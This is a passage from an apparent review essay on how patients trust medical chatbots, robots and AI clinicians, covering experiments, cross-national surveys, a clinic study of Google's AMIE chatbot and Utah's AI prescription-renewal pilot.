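Social presence is related to trust both directly (0.265) and through lower privacy concern (−0.375 × −0.273 = 0.10), for a total of about 0.37. Multiplying this total by 0.675, the link between trust and willingness to disclose, gives 0.25, so people who felt one standard deviation more social presence were about a quarter of a standard deviation more willing to disclose.

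These results suggest that a chatbot should seem friendly but does not need to seem lifelike. However, the researchers controlled only the chatbot's face and wording, not how friendly each person found it, so the coefficients are correlations. Someone who likes a chatbot for any reason will probably call it both friendly and trustworthy. The paper also compares the six versions only on the three perceptions, so it does not directly show that an animated face raised trust.

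Social presence may also increase concern about privacy. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it made people feel watched. Participants in Gratch and colleagues' study feared judgement less when they thought no human was involved. A patient with an embarrassing symptom may want a machine that is friendly but obviously not a person.

### When the task matters more than the robot

*Privacy and utility perceptions of social robots in healthcare* (Jayaraman, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of human likeness. The researchers asked 239 people to imagine that they had recently had a stroke, and showed each person cartoon animations of one of three robots helping them. Moro looks like a machine, Pepper has a simplified face and body, and Geminoid is an android built to look like a real person.

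Everyone saw their robot in three scenes, each stopping just before something might go wrong. In a waiting room, the robot checked the patient in and then, with the patient's bladder problem still on its screen, turned towards someone else. In a hospital room, the patient began to fall as the robot helped them stand. At home, a friend came to visit after the patient had told the robot about an embarrassing experience.

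The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. When rating usefulness, participants assumed that the robot had failed to clear its screen, catch the patient or keep the secret.

| What people rated | Waiting room | Hospital room | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the robot acts in the patient's interest | 3.53 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| Overall concern about privacy and safety | 2.65 | 2.81 | 2.69 |
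| Concern about physical intrusion | 2.10 | 2.03 | 2.34 |
| Willingness to disclose health information | 3.11 | 3.17 | 2.69 |
| Usefulness despite the failure | 2.65 | 2.43 | 3.14 |

All five ratings differed significantly between scenes, but none did between robots. The android did no better or worse than the other robots, which neither theory would predict.

People trusted the robot most at home, yet were least willing to tell it about their health there. (The paper's discussion describes people as likely to disclose information at home, but its figures show the opposite.) A patient can evidently believe that a machine means to help and still not want to confide in it. The story probably explains their reluctance, because in a preliminary test most viewers of the home scene assumed that the robot had told the friend. Contextual integrity would predict this reaction, since a friend is the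 wrong recipient for something a patient told a carer in confidence.

The experiment was better at detecting the effect of the scene than that of the robot. Each participant saw three scenes but only one robot, whereas Li and colleagues' participants saw every version of the chatbot and could easily notice the differences. Turning the robots into cartoons also made them more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, Geminoid's human likeness fell from 93 to 71 and Pepper's from 42 to 24, so a cartoon android may not look human enough to seem uncanny.

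Even the scenes had small effects, accounting for at most 6% of the variation in any rating. The researchers changed the place, the task and the possible failure together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It still suggests that a patient considering a robot for her home will care more about whether it keeps her information private than about whether it has a human face.

### Imagining a humanoid doctor

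For *An investigation of public trust in autonomous humanoid AI robot doctors*, Kim (2024) asked people in the United States to imagine a robot family doctor that looked and communicated like a human. They compared it with a human doctor by answering standard questions about trust on a scale from 1 (definitely the robot) to 5 (definitely the human doctor), where 3 meant both were equally likely to deserve trust. The average was 3.14, which Kim interpreted as nearly equal trust.

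That average combines very different answers.

| Statement | Average (above 3 favours the human) |
|---|---|
| Is totally honest about all the treatment options | 2.56 |
| Has medical skills as good as they should be | 2.78 |
| Keeps what we discuss private | 2.90 |
| Really cares about me as a person | 3.17 |
| Has my complete trust, all in all | 3.68 |
| I would not worry about putting my life in this doctor's hands | 3.77 |

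People expected the robot to be slightly more honest and more skilled, but they still preferred to trust a human with their lives. The human doctor scored clearly higher on the statements about overall trust, which probably come closest to what a patient has to decide.

The sample was also weak. Students posted the survey link on their own social media, and anyone who saw it could answer. Of the 413 people whose answers Kim used, about two-thirds were under 30, and women outnumbered men by three to one. Men leaned towards the robot (2.86) and women towards the human (3.23), so equal numbers would have lowered the average to about 3.05. The excess of women made the robot look slightly less popular, but people who choose to answer a survey about robot doctors may be unusually keen on them. Kim also described only one kind of robot, so the survey can't show whether its human appearance helped.

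### Machines that patients have met

*Response to a Relational Agent by Hospital Patients with Depressive Symptoms* (Bickmore, Mitchell and colleagues, 2010) describes a virtual nurse called Elizabeth, an animated woman who appeared on a bedside touchscreen when hospital patients in Boston were about to go home. She used a synthetic voice to take them through a booklet about their medicines, appointments and diet, usually in 30 to 40 minutes. She made small talk, expressed sympathy, offered breaks and checked that patients had understood. Patients replied by touching one of the answers shown on the screen.

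The 131 patients in the analysis rated their satisfaction at about 6.5 out of 7 on average. In the results, 36% preferred the virtual nurse to their doctors or nurses, 24% preferred a doctor or nurse, and 40% were neutral, although according to the paper's abstract most preferred the virtual nurse. The machine still did better here than in most of the experiments with imaginary patients.

Patients said they liked how much information and time the virtual nurse gave them. One called her better than a human nurse, who sometimes "just gives you the paper". An earlier trial had shown that half an hour with a human nurse reduced readmissions, but hospitals could not easily spare the staff. Patients were therefore comparing the virtual nurse with people who had less time for them. No group received the same lesson without an animated figure, so it is unclear how much her face contributed to their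 approval.

The 19 patients with symptoms of major depression reported a stronger bond with the virtual nurse than the others did (6.2 compared with 5.5 out of 7). Patients who had trouble reading medical words also reported a stronger bond, and they asked her more questions. The researchers suggest that she spared these patients some stigma because she let them go at their own pace and didn't judge them.

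Patients can also accept a machine that looks nothing like a person. In *Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems*, Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues (2021) sent a four-legged robot to 40 patients in a Boston emergency department between April and August 2020. The robot carried a tablet on which a clinician interviewed them by video. Of the patients, 92.5% were satisfied with the robot, and 82.5% found the conversation as satisfactory as one in person.

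This study is good evidence that an odd-looking body need not put patients off, but weak evidence that patients trust robots. A clinician steered the robot and asked all the questions, so the face patients saw was human. The study also took place in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when keeping a distance protected both patients and clinicians. Eleven of the 51 people invited did not take part, one because of a technical fault, and those who refused may have liked the robot less than those who took part.

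Chai and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults in August 2020 about what a hospital robot might do, and deliberately did not show or describe one.

| Task for a robot | Somewhat or extremely useful |
|---|---|
| Measuring vital signs without contact | 76% |
| Turning a patient in bed | 74% |
| Helping with a remote interview | 66% |
| Taking a nose or mouth swab | 50% |
| Drawing blood | 42% |
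| Placing an intravenous line | 39% |

Support was lowest for tasks that involve a needle. Turning a patient in bed requires far more contact than a swab does, so people seem to mind a robot piercing or probing the body more than touching it.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interactive Robot-Assisted Virtual Health Coaching for Health Literacy* (2025) studied people with chronic kidney disease. Those coached with the help of a human-like robot called Kebbi improved more in health literacy and knowledge of their disease than a comparison group. However, the researchers did not assign people at random, and the group coached with the robot was younger. The gains may also have come from the coaching rather than the robot's body. Patients can also learn from a robot without trusting it to make decisions.

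### Voice, posture and touch

A robot's behaviour can attract attention whatever its face looks like. Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, had 181 people at the University of Auckland check in for an imaginary doctor's appointment with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of its behaviour:

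- It leaned forward while the person spoke.
- It made personal remarks, such as "I'm a little nervous about this task".
- It raised and lowered the pitch of its voice to express emotion.
- It did none of these things.

In one study, people looked at a robot longer when it leaned forward or made personal remarks than when it did neither. They also found these two versions more stimulating than the others. Changing the pitch of its voice did not help, and people found that version the least interesting. An earlier study the researchers cite found that people preferred a robot with a high voice to one with a low voice, so pitch may matter in other ways.

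The experiment measured attention and engagement, not trust. The personal remarks also raise a question of honesty, because a robot that calls itself nervous is making a false statement. A patient who later thinks about this may wonder what else the robot has made up.

People judge a robot's character even from a written story that doesn't describe its appearance. In Chita-Tegmark's *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes* (2019), 188 people read such a story, in which a robot told a clinician how a patient's treatment was going. When the robot's report focused on the patient's needs and choices, people thought the robot had more emotional intelligence than when it focused on how closely the patient had followed the plan. They also thought better of the patient. The way a robot talks about a patient could therefore affect how staff treat that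 patient, as well as whether the patient likes the robot.

Touch is a harder test of trust because the patient cannot keep her distance. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, Chen, King and colleagues (2013) describe in full an experiment they first reported in 2011. In a laboratory, a robot called Cody reached out and gently wiped the forearms of 56 people with a towel-covered paddle. It told each person either that it was cleaning the arm or that it was comforting them, and it said this either before or after the touch.

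A robot touched people with the same movement each time, but they liked it more when they thought it was cleaning them. Those who thought it was comforting them agreed more often that they would have preferred it not to touch them. Even so, everyone let the robot touch them again.

If participants had thought of Cody as a device, like an automatic blood-pressure cuff, the stated purpose of its touch should not have mattered. The result therefore supports Nass and Moon. Participants may even have been applying a rule they use with human nurses, since the researchers cite a study of older hospice patients who were comfortable with a nurse's touch only when it served a task. A simpler explanation is that cleaning an arm is useful whoever does it, while a touch may comfort only if someone means it. Hatherley's argument that machines have no motives would then apply more to comfort than to cleaning.

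People also responded less favourably when the robot announced the touch in advance. The researchers suggest that its voice may have startled people and that the approaching arm was warning enough, but they could not establish the reason. Whether patients understand why a robot is touching them may matter more than whether its face looks kind. Charlie Kemp, one of the researchers, said in a Georgia Tech press release that designers had to consider how people interpret a robot's intentions, as well as make care robots safe and effective.

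### When appearance matters

Appearance probably affects first impressions most, when patients know little else about a machine. After half an hour with the virtual nurse, they talked about her patience and her explanations. Someone who opens an unfamiliar app and sees a smiling face has no such experience to judge it by.

Seeming human also matters more when a machine takes on a social or emotional role. In the Penn State experiment, a second opinion from an AI affected trust in a simulated doctor only among people who found the doctor human-like. For a scan or a blood test, a patient has more reason to care about accuracy, pain and who will see the result.

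This division is partly a guess, because no experiment here varied a machine's appearance and its accuracy together. Researchers could have patients use friendly and plain versions of both a good and a poor symptom checker for several weeks, and see whether the face affects their trust less as they learn how often the checker is right.

### Trust that a face has not earned

The main objection to friendly design is that it can raise trust in a bad machine as much as in a good one. In another experiment described in The Conversation, several robots displayed answers to a difficult maths problem, and participants had to decide quickly which answer was correct from the robots' appearance alone. Most repeatedly chose a robot with a happy or neutral face. This doesn't show that a smile would outweigh a known record of mistakes, but patients choosing a chatbot often have little more than its appearance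 to judge by.

Suppose a patient expects a symptom checker to be right 70% of the time, and a friendly face raises this to 80%. The face brings her trust closer to the truth if the checker is right 90% of the time, but worsens her over-trust if it is right only 60% of the time. Any company can add a friendly face to any product, so the face doesn't help patients tell a good machine from a bad one and, in Lee and See's terms, doesn't improve the resolution of their trust.

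Designers could make machines look no more capable than they are. Some participants in Jayaraman and colleagues' study warned against overstating what robots can do, and one wondered whether a much simpler robot could do the same jobs. But a plainer machine might put off the patients who felt closest to the virtual nurse, including those who struggled to read medical words.

Designers could instead use a machine's facial expressions to inform patients. The researcher in The Conversation suggests a serious face for serious medical messages. A machine could also look doubtful when it is unsure, but this would help only if it could tell when it was likely to be wrong, because looking confident while mistaken would be worse than showing no expression.

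A more reliable safeguard is to design the service so that patients' safety does not depend on how much they trust the machine's face. The virtual nurse tested patients on their medicines and gave a human nurse a list of the questions it could not answer. A patient who trusted it too much could still go home misunderstanding a medicine, but someone was more likely to notice first.

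## How culture and country shape trust in medical machines

Patients in Boston liked the virtual nurse, and people in China rated the chatbot Xiaoling, but neither group's reactions necessarily apply in the other country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat about everyday topics with more and less human-like versions of a chatbot. They found that a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

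Culture is a vague explanation for such differences, because the word covers at least four things, each of which could raise or lower trust.

| What differs | How it could raise trust in a machine clinician | How it could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as individualism or deference to authority | People who defer to doctors accept a machine that a doctor recommends | People who prize independence dislike a machine that decides for them |
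| Beliefs about whether objects have minds | A machine with a spirit of its own might mean well | A machine that only calculates cannot care |
| Experience of the health system | People who trust their hospital trust its software too | People who distrust their hospital distrust its software too |
| Exposure to technology | Familiar machines are less alarming | People have seen machines fail |

According to Esade's *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, people in individualistic cultures tend to see AI as a threat to their autonomy, while people in collectivist cultures are likely to see it as an extension of themselves. Beliefs about minds may affect whether people accept Hatherley's argument that nobody can really trust a machine because it has no motives. Someone who thinks that a stone or a tree can have a spirit may not find the argument convincing.

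The causes also matter in practice because a hospital can't change its patients' religion, but it can treat them better or let them try a machine before they depend on it.

### Hospital patients in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the largest international survey of patients on the subject. Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries filled in a questionnaire. About half were visiting radiology departments.

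Overall, 57.6% of patients viewed the use of AI in medicine positively, but only 43.9% had much or very much trust in AI to give them reliable information about their health. Asked who should make a diagnosis if AI were about as accurate as doctors, 72.9% wanted the two to work together and the doctor to make the final decision. Only 6.6% wanted doctors to work without AI, and 4.4% wanted AI to work alone.

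The next table gives results by continent, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Where the hospital was | Patients | Positive about AI in medicine | Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision | Worried that AI could replace doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,764 | 55% | 36% | 66% |
| Asia | 3,473 | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| North America | 2,284 | 63% | 45% | 73% |
| South America | 1,336 | 53% | 39% | 58% |
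| Africa | 728 | 51% | 42% | 58% |
| Australia | 221 | 48% | 37% | 71% |

Patients in Asia were the most willing to let AI make a vital decision and the least worried that it would replace doctors. But the regions are broad. Asia includes India and Vietnam as well as China and Japan, and North America includes Mexico.

Busch and colleagues warn that their data do not allow meaningful comparisons between countries. About 22% of the variation in answers was between hospitals, and the study included fewer than two hospitals per country on average. If patients at the only hospital studied in a country are keen on AI, the reason could be the country or just that hospital. The same problem affects the continents where the study included few hospitals.

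Health made a bigger difference than geography. Of patients who described their health as very poor, 56% viewed AI in medicine negatively, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Of those in very poor health, 26% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 50% of those in very good health. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals.

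The researchers suggest that people become more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care, which would fit the finding by Longoni and colleagues that people mind a machine less when the patient is someone else. But the researchers also point out that people with long illnesses are more often depressed and have had more chances to be misdiagnosed, which could make them more pessimistic about any new treatment. Only about 200 patients reported very poor health, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

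The survey took place when few patients had used a chatbot for medical advice. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a more recent survey by the polling company Ipsos, covered 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos asked about AI in general, so someone may have been excited about its effect on the economy and still want a human doctor.

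Attitudes to AI may differ more between rich and poorer countries than between East and West. Chen and Cui cite a University of Queensland study of 17 countries in which Americans viewed AI much as people in other rich countries did, but were more sceptical of it than people in China, India and South Africa.

### Do East Asians trust robots more?

Newspapers have often claimed that Asians, especially the Japanese, love robots while Westerners fear them. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, offer three possible reasons. Buddhism and Shinto, an old Japanese religion, encourage people to see humans and other things as parts of one natural world, whereas Christianity set humans apart. Japanese comics feature friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while Hollywood films such as *The Terminator* show dangerous ones. Asia also has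 more robots, so people there have more chances to get used to them.

Some of the studies they review support the claim. In one, Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did. In another, parents in Spain viewed robots that teach children more negatively than parents in Korea and Japan did. Other studies found no difference or the opposite, and the researchers acknowledge that most of their explanations are untested.

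MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared staff at Osaka University and Indiana University. They asked people directly about their attitudes and also gave them a test that makes it harder to give socially acceptable answers. People use just two keys to sort pictures of robots and humans, along with pleasant and unpleasant words. Someone who associates humans with pleasant things should sort faster when pictures of humans and pleasant words share a key.

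Japanese and American men both said they preferred people to robots, by 1.76 and 2.23 points respectively on a seven-point scale. On the sorting test, both groups associated pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, with no significant difference between the countries. In a second test, both associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so more than the Japanese.

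The Japanese men also had about 70% more experiences with robots, such as seeing, reading about or building them, yet their feelings toward robots were only slightly warmer. The Japanese group was 95% male and the American group about half, but the figures above compare only men. University staff may differ from patients in both countries.

Surveys comparing attitudes to humanoid robots in Japan and the United Kingdom have contradicted each other. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people how they would feel if these robots became widespread. The British were less negative than the Japanese, but they did not want robots to do work that calls for human qualities such as empathy, which would include much of nursing. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, reports a later online survey with a different questionnaire,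 in which the British were more negative. Since the result reversed between two surveys by overlapping teams, any real difference is probably small or depends on the question.

More recent work with chatbots gives little support to the idea that religion explains the difference. In their first study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes and rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States. If Shinto led people to see minds in machines, Japan's rating should have been among the highest.

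When people explained their ratings, they mostly mentioned how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned a soul or consciousness. The samples of about 100 people per country are too small to rank the countries precisely, but the gap between the two groups is large.

None of this work concerned medicine, but experiments in Japan did, and they found the same preference for doctors that researchers have found in the West. In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018) reported two experiments with 165 and 139 people. Participants trusted both an AI and a human more if it shared their views on how to treat the patient, but they trusted the AI less overall.

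Yokoi, Eguchi and colleagues later asked 415 people to imagine that a physician or an AI had examined them and prescribed medicine. People trusted the AI less than the doctor, even when it had learned which treatment they wanted and suggested it. This counts against uniqueness neglect as a full explanation, because an AI that learns a patient's wishes is not treating her as an average case. The experiments didn't compare Japan with another country, so they can't show whether Japanese people mind a machine doctor more or less than others do.

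In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) found that people in both China and the United States trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than they trusted distant people. The study was not about medical care. If the finding applies there, a patient in either country might prefer her family doctor to a chatbot, but prefer the chatbot to a doctor she has never met.

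### The same medical question in two countries

The best way to test the East-West claim would be to give patients in, say, Japan and Germany the same medical task, but researchers seldom do this. Of the 41 papers on public attitudes that Godinho Nascimento and colleagues reviewed, 15 came from the United States and 8 from China, but only one covered two countries.

The closest comparisons are within Europe. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* surveyed people with life-threatening heart disease in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, using the same questions in each country. Patients in all three countries strongly supported software that predicts their personal risk, expected openness about how it was used, and wanted to share decisions with their doctor. Few wanted to delegate decisions to an algorithm. German patients were somewhat more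 favourable to AI, and Dutch patients were slightly less insistent on openness. In their pandemic survey, Frank and colleagues asked people in both Denmark and France whether they wanted an AI to diagnose them, and very few did.

These results suggest that national differences are small among rich neighbouring countries with public or near-universal healthcare, but they provide little evidence about countries that differ more. Comparing separate studies doesn't solve this problem, because researchers asked different questions in each country. In the Chinese choice experiments, for instance, people liked AI with a doctor's confirmation best, but researchers told them how accurate each option was, which they did not do in most of the American studies.

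### Good doctors, good hospitals and trust in AI

Patients' experience of their own health system may affect their trust in medical machines more than their nationality does, but it is not obvious whether it raises or lowers that trust. Alharbi, Aljabri and Ali (2026) studied this in *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*. They surveyed visitors to four primary care centres in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in October and November 2025, and analysed answers from 543 people.

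Patients who were more satisfied with their care trusted AI more, while those with a better relationship with their doctor trusted it less. Among patients who rate their relationship with their doctor equally, the study's model predicts that trust in AI will be 0.54 points higher for those who are one point more satisfied with their care. Among equally satisfied patients, it predicts that trust will be 0.34 points lower for those who rate the relationship one point higher.

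A good relationship with a doctor also tends to make patients more satisfied, so the two effects partly cancel out:

| How a one-point better relationship goes with trust in AI | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Through greater satisfaction | +0.14 |
| Directly | −0.31 |
| In total | −0.18 |

This pattern makes sense because a patient who thinks her clinic is well run may assume that it chooses good software, but she has less need of the software if she has a doctor who knows her. In the threshold described earlier, a good doctor raises the value of the alternative to AI. But the patients with better doctors also trusted AI itself less, which the threshold alone would not predict.

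The finding about satisfaction is fragile. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, satisfaction had almost no relation to trust in AI (a correlation of 0.03). They say this is because patients with better relationships with their doctors were less satisfied, but the figure in the first row of the table can be positive only if those patients were more satisfied. The finding about doctors appears without adjustment, but it is weak. With a correlation of −0.11, patients' relationships with their doctors account for only about 1% of the variation in trust.

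Age mattered more than either, with people aged 65 and over scoring 1.54 points lower on trust in AI than those aged 18 to 25. Only about one visitor in ten took part, 74% of participants were men, and people who scan a code on a clinic noticeboard to fill in a survey may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. The study also can't show whether these relationships are specific to Saudi Arabia, because it included no other country.

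Other studies support the idea that trust in a hospital carries over to its machines. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review, describes patients at a Cambridge hospital who helped researchers develop medical AI. It quotes the researchers' warning that these patients may have had "implicit faith in the institutions", which would be hard to achieve where people distrust doctors and hospitals. In the interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients' trust in the AI rested on good past experiences with health professionals.

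But distrust of doctors can also make a machine more attractive. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues note that Black and low-income people are more likely to die from many diseases, and argue that algorithms are less likely than doctors to make biased decisions. According to Yam and colleagues' review, people in Singapore viewed algorithms in healthcare more favourably when the researchers drew attention to unequal access to care.

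That reminder may have had an unusually strong effect. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that Americans strongly preferred that human professionals make medical decisions, even though they thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions.

Distrust of a hospital may make patients less willing to use a medical machine or more willing, depending on who provides it. A patient who thinks her hospital treats people like her badly has little reason to trust its software, but she might well ask an independent chatbot for a second opinion. No study described here tested this by varying the provider.

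### Ethnic differences within the United States

People in the same country also differ. The table combines two results from Pew's June 2026 survey. Pew Research Center published the first, and Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reported the second.

| Group | Use AI chatbots for health | Feel they have little or no say over AI in their care |
|---|---|---|
| Asian adults (English speakers only) | 56% | 42% |
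| Hispanic adults | 39% | 40% |
| Black adults | 35% | 43% |
| White adults | 29% | 60% |

Age, education and income could each explain part of the first column, but none of them alone could explain why 56% of Asian Americans used chatbots for health. Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 did so, as did 44% of college graduates and 48% of upper-income adults. If every Asian American were under 30 and used chatbots at the average rate for that age, the figure would be only 44%. The three factors together might explain the figure, since a young, well-paid graduate is probably more likely to use a chatbot than the average person in any of these groups. Pew's published figures do not separate the three factors.

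The 10-point gap between Hispanic and White adults is easier to explain by age, because Hispanic Americans are younger on average. The next table applies Pew's rates for each age group to two invented populations.

| Age | Use chatbots for health | Share of a younger population | Share of an older population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 32% | 20% | 27% |
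| 65 and over | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| **Predicted use overall** | | **37%** | **32%** |

Age alone produces a 5-point gap here, about half the actual gap. Education makes the rest harder to explain, because Hispanic and Black Americans are less likely than White Americans to have a degree, and people without degrees use chatbots less.

Lack of access to doctors doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since lower-income adults use chatbots much less, but it could still matter for some people in each group. To find out, pollsters would need to publish each ethnic group's reasons for using chatbots.

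Distrust of doctors is hard to judge from these figures, because the question was about AI, and someone can feel powerless over her clinic's software while trusting her doctor completely. White adults were the most likely to feel they had no say over AI in their care, yet they used chatbots for health least, so a wish to regain control does not obviously explain who uses them. Pew notes that the groups differ similarly in their use of chatbots for any purpose. The simplest explanation may be that people who already use a chatbot for work or study also ask it about their health.

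People can use a chatbot without trusting it, so these figures don't show which group trusts medical AI most. Robertson and colleagues recruited extra people from minority groups for their experiment on diagnosis because they thought some groups might be particularly distrustful. Pollsters would also need to recruit extra people from small groups to compare them reliably.

### Why countries are hard to compare

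Translation is a difficulty because a word for "trust" in one language may be closer to "rely on" or "believe" in another. Busch and colleagues offered their questionnaire in 26 languages, but tested in Berlin how well patients understood it.

People in different places may also use the same scale differently. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 29% of patients in Africa chose one of the two most extreme answers about AI in medicine, compared with 14% in Europe. But 43% of the African patients also rated their own health as very poor or very good, compared with 16% of the Europeans. The difference in answers about AI may therefore be partly due to how people fill in questionnaires, rather than to more divided opinion in Africa.

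One remedy is to compare the difference between people's ratings of doctors and AI in each country, instead of the ratings themselves. Suppose people in one country give a doctor 4.5 out of 5 and an AI 4.0, while people in another give them 3.8 and 3.3. Both groups rate the AI 0.5 points lower than the doctor, although people in the first country seem to trust AI more if only the AI ratings are compared.

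*CompanionSim* (2026) found a similar pattern in four countries. People in Nigeria rated chatbots higher than people in the other three did, but when a chatbot behaved like a companion, ratings changed by similar amounts in every country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did find different reactions in different countries, so the way people use rating scales can't explain all the differences between countries.

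Online surveys can also skew comparisons between countries because they miss people without internet access, who are more common in poorer countries. A survey may compare ordinary Germans with Nigerians who have unusually good internet access. MacDorman and colleagues noted that some earlier studies had even recruited members of online robot forums.

Finally, a person's country is a poor proxy for their culture. Most of the Asian evidence that Yam and colleagues discuss comes from China, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and little comes from South and Southeast Asia. Asian and White Americans' use of chatbots for health differs by 27 points. That gap is wider than the one between any two continents in patients' general view of medical AI, although the two surveys asked about different things.

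Researchers would have to measure each person's values, beliefs about machines, experience of healthcare and use of technology to separate the four meanings of culture, then give everyone the same medical choice. Immigrants would be especially informative because they have changed health systems but not where they grew up. If Japanese patients in Chicago made the same choices as their American neighbours, the health system would be a more likely explanation than Shinto for differences between the two countries.

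## What patients do when a machine clinician is available

Most participants in the experiments only read about a machine clinician or imagined one. A few health services have now offered patients a real one, so researchers can see who accepts, who drops out and who comes back. But usage records seldom show why a patient used the machine.

### A chatbot before the appointment

The most detailed evidence about trust comes from a primary care clinic in Boston, where 100 patients with urgent appointments first described their symptoms to AMIE, a chatbot from Google. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which ran from April to November 2025. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient answered AMIE's questions about the problem, could correct its summary of the answers, and received suggestions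 of possible diagnoses to discuss. The research team then sent the transcript to the clinician who would see the patient.

Another doctor watched every chat on a shared screen, with camera and microphone off, and could stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk of harm. No doctor had to stop a chat. Afterwards, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. In one chat, AMIE had treated a past operation as if it were still to come.

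Patients answered questions about their attitudes to AI in general before the chat, after it, and after the appointment. Their attitudes became more positive after the chat (p < 0.001) and stayed about the same after the appointment. They saw AI as more useful and had fewer concerns about it.

Unlike most polls, this study surveyed the same people before and after they used a medical chatbot, but it had no comparison group. Patients filled in the second questionnaire after talking to the doctor who had watched the chat, so the doctor may have contributed to the improvement.

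Patients were more guarded about AMIE itself. Fewer than half felt it would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Fewer than one in ten gave an unfavourable answer, so most of the others were undecided. Yet a majority would be happy to use AMIE again, so patients can evidently be willing to use a chatbot before they decide whether they trust it.

Actors who played patients in earlier tests of AMIE trusted it more than the real patients did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that simulations may have basic limits as a test of patients' experience. One likely reason is that actors describe someone else's symptoms and don't risk exposing their own medical information. Experiments with imaginary patients may overestimate trust for the same reason.

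The patients' caution was reasonable. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 56%. Patients who used the list to prepare questions trusted AMIE about the right amount, because anyone who took the first suggestion as the answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

These patients also gave up very little. They kept their appointment, and a clinician still made the diagnosis and chose the treatment. They mainly gave up time and information, and the clinician did not always use the information. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or its summary.

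### Who agreed to take part

The clinic offered patients $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview, then raised the payments to $50 halfway through the study because recruitment was slow. So patients were not eager to try the chatbot, even though it was free, a doctor was watching, and they would have another appointment afterward.

It's impossible to say how many patients refused, because the 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study include visits by patients the researchers did not invite. They excluded, among others, people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not have English as their main language. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, not just a phone.

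Of the 140 people who agreed by telephone, 20 never completed the consent form and 6 did not turn up for the chat. Another 14 started the chat but did not finish or were not counted, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the study's rules. Participants had to complete a consent form, use a special login and join a video call with screen sharing, and the doctors who watched the chats said this setup was a barrier for patients. Some of those who dropped out may also have had second thoughts about AI. But because the study made the chatbot much less convenient than an ordinary one, slow recruitment is only weak evidence of distrust.

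The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits. Older people trusted AI less in the Riyadh survey, so a group with the usual mix of ages might have given AMIE lower ratings. The volunteers weren't all enthusiasts, though. Only 24% had used a chatbot for their own health before, and 38% used chatbots for any purpose less than once a month or never.

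### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Doctronic's patients in Utah give up more control than AMIE's did, because they may get their medicine without an appointment. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's pilot began in December 2025, a month before the state announced it.

The software verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks her questions, checks that she is in Utah, and screens her medicines against a commercial database of drug interactions, according to Doctronic's web page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026). She has to confirm her identity and location again for every renewal. The company says the whole process takes a few minutes, but under its agreement with the state, the time from request to pharmacy is formally measured only in the last phase of the pilot. Until then, a patient may also have to wait for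 a physician to approve the order.

The list of about 190 drugs excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as strong painkillers and ADHD stimulants. Patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician.

Gizmodo reported that insurance or an annual fee would eventually replace the $4 charge per renewal. By July 2026, Doctronic was offering renewals free, so records of use since then can't show what patients would pay. That matters because even a small charge put off tuberculosis patients in the Chinese choice experiment.

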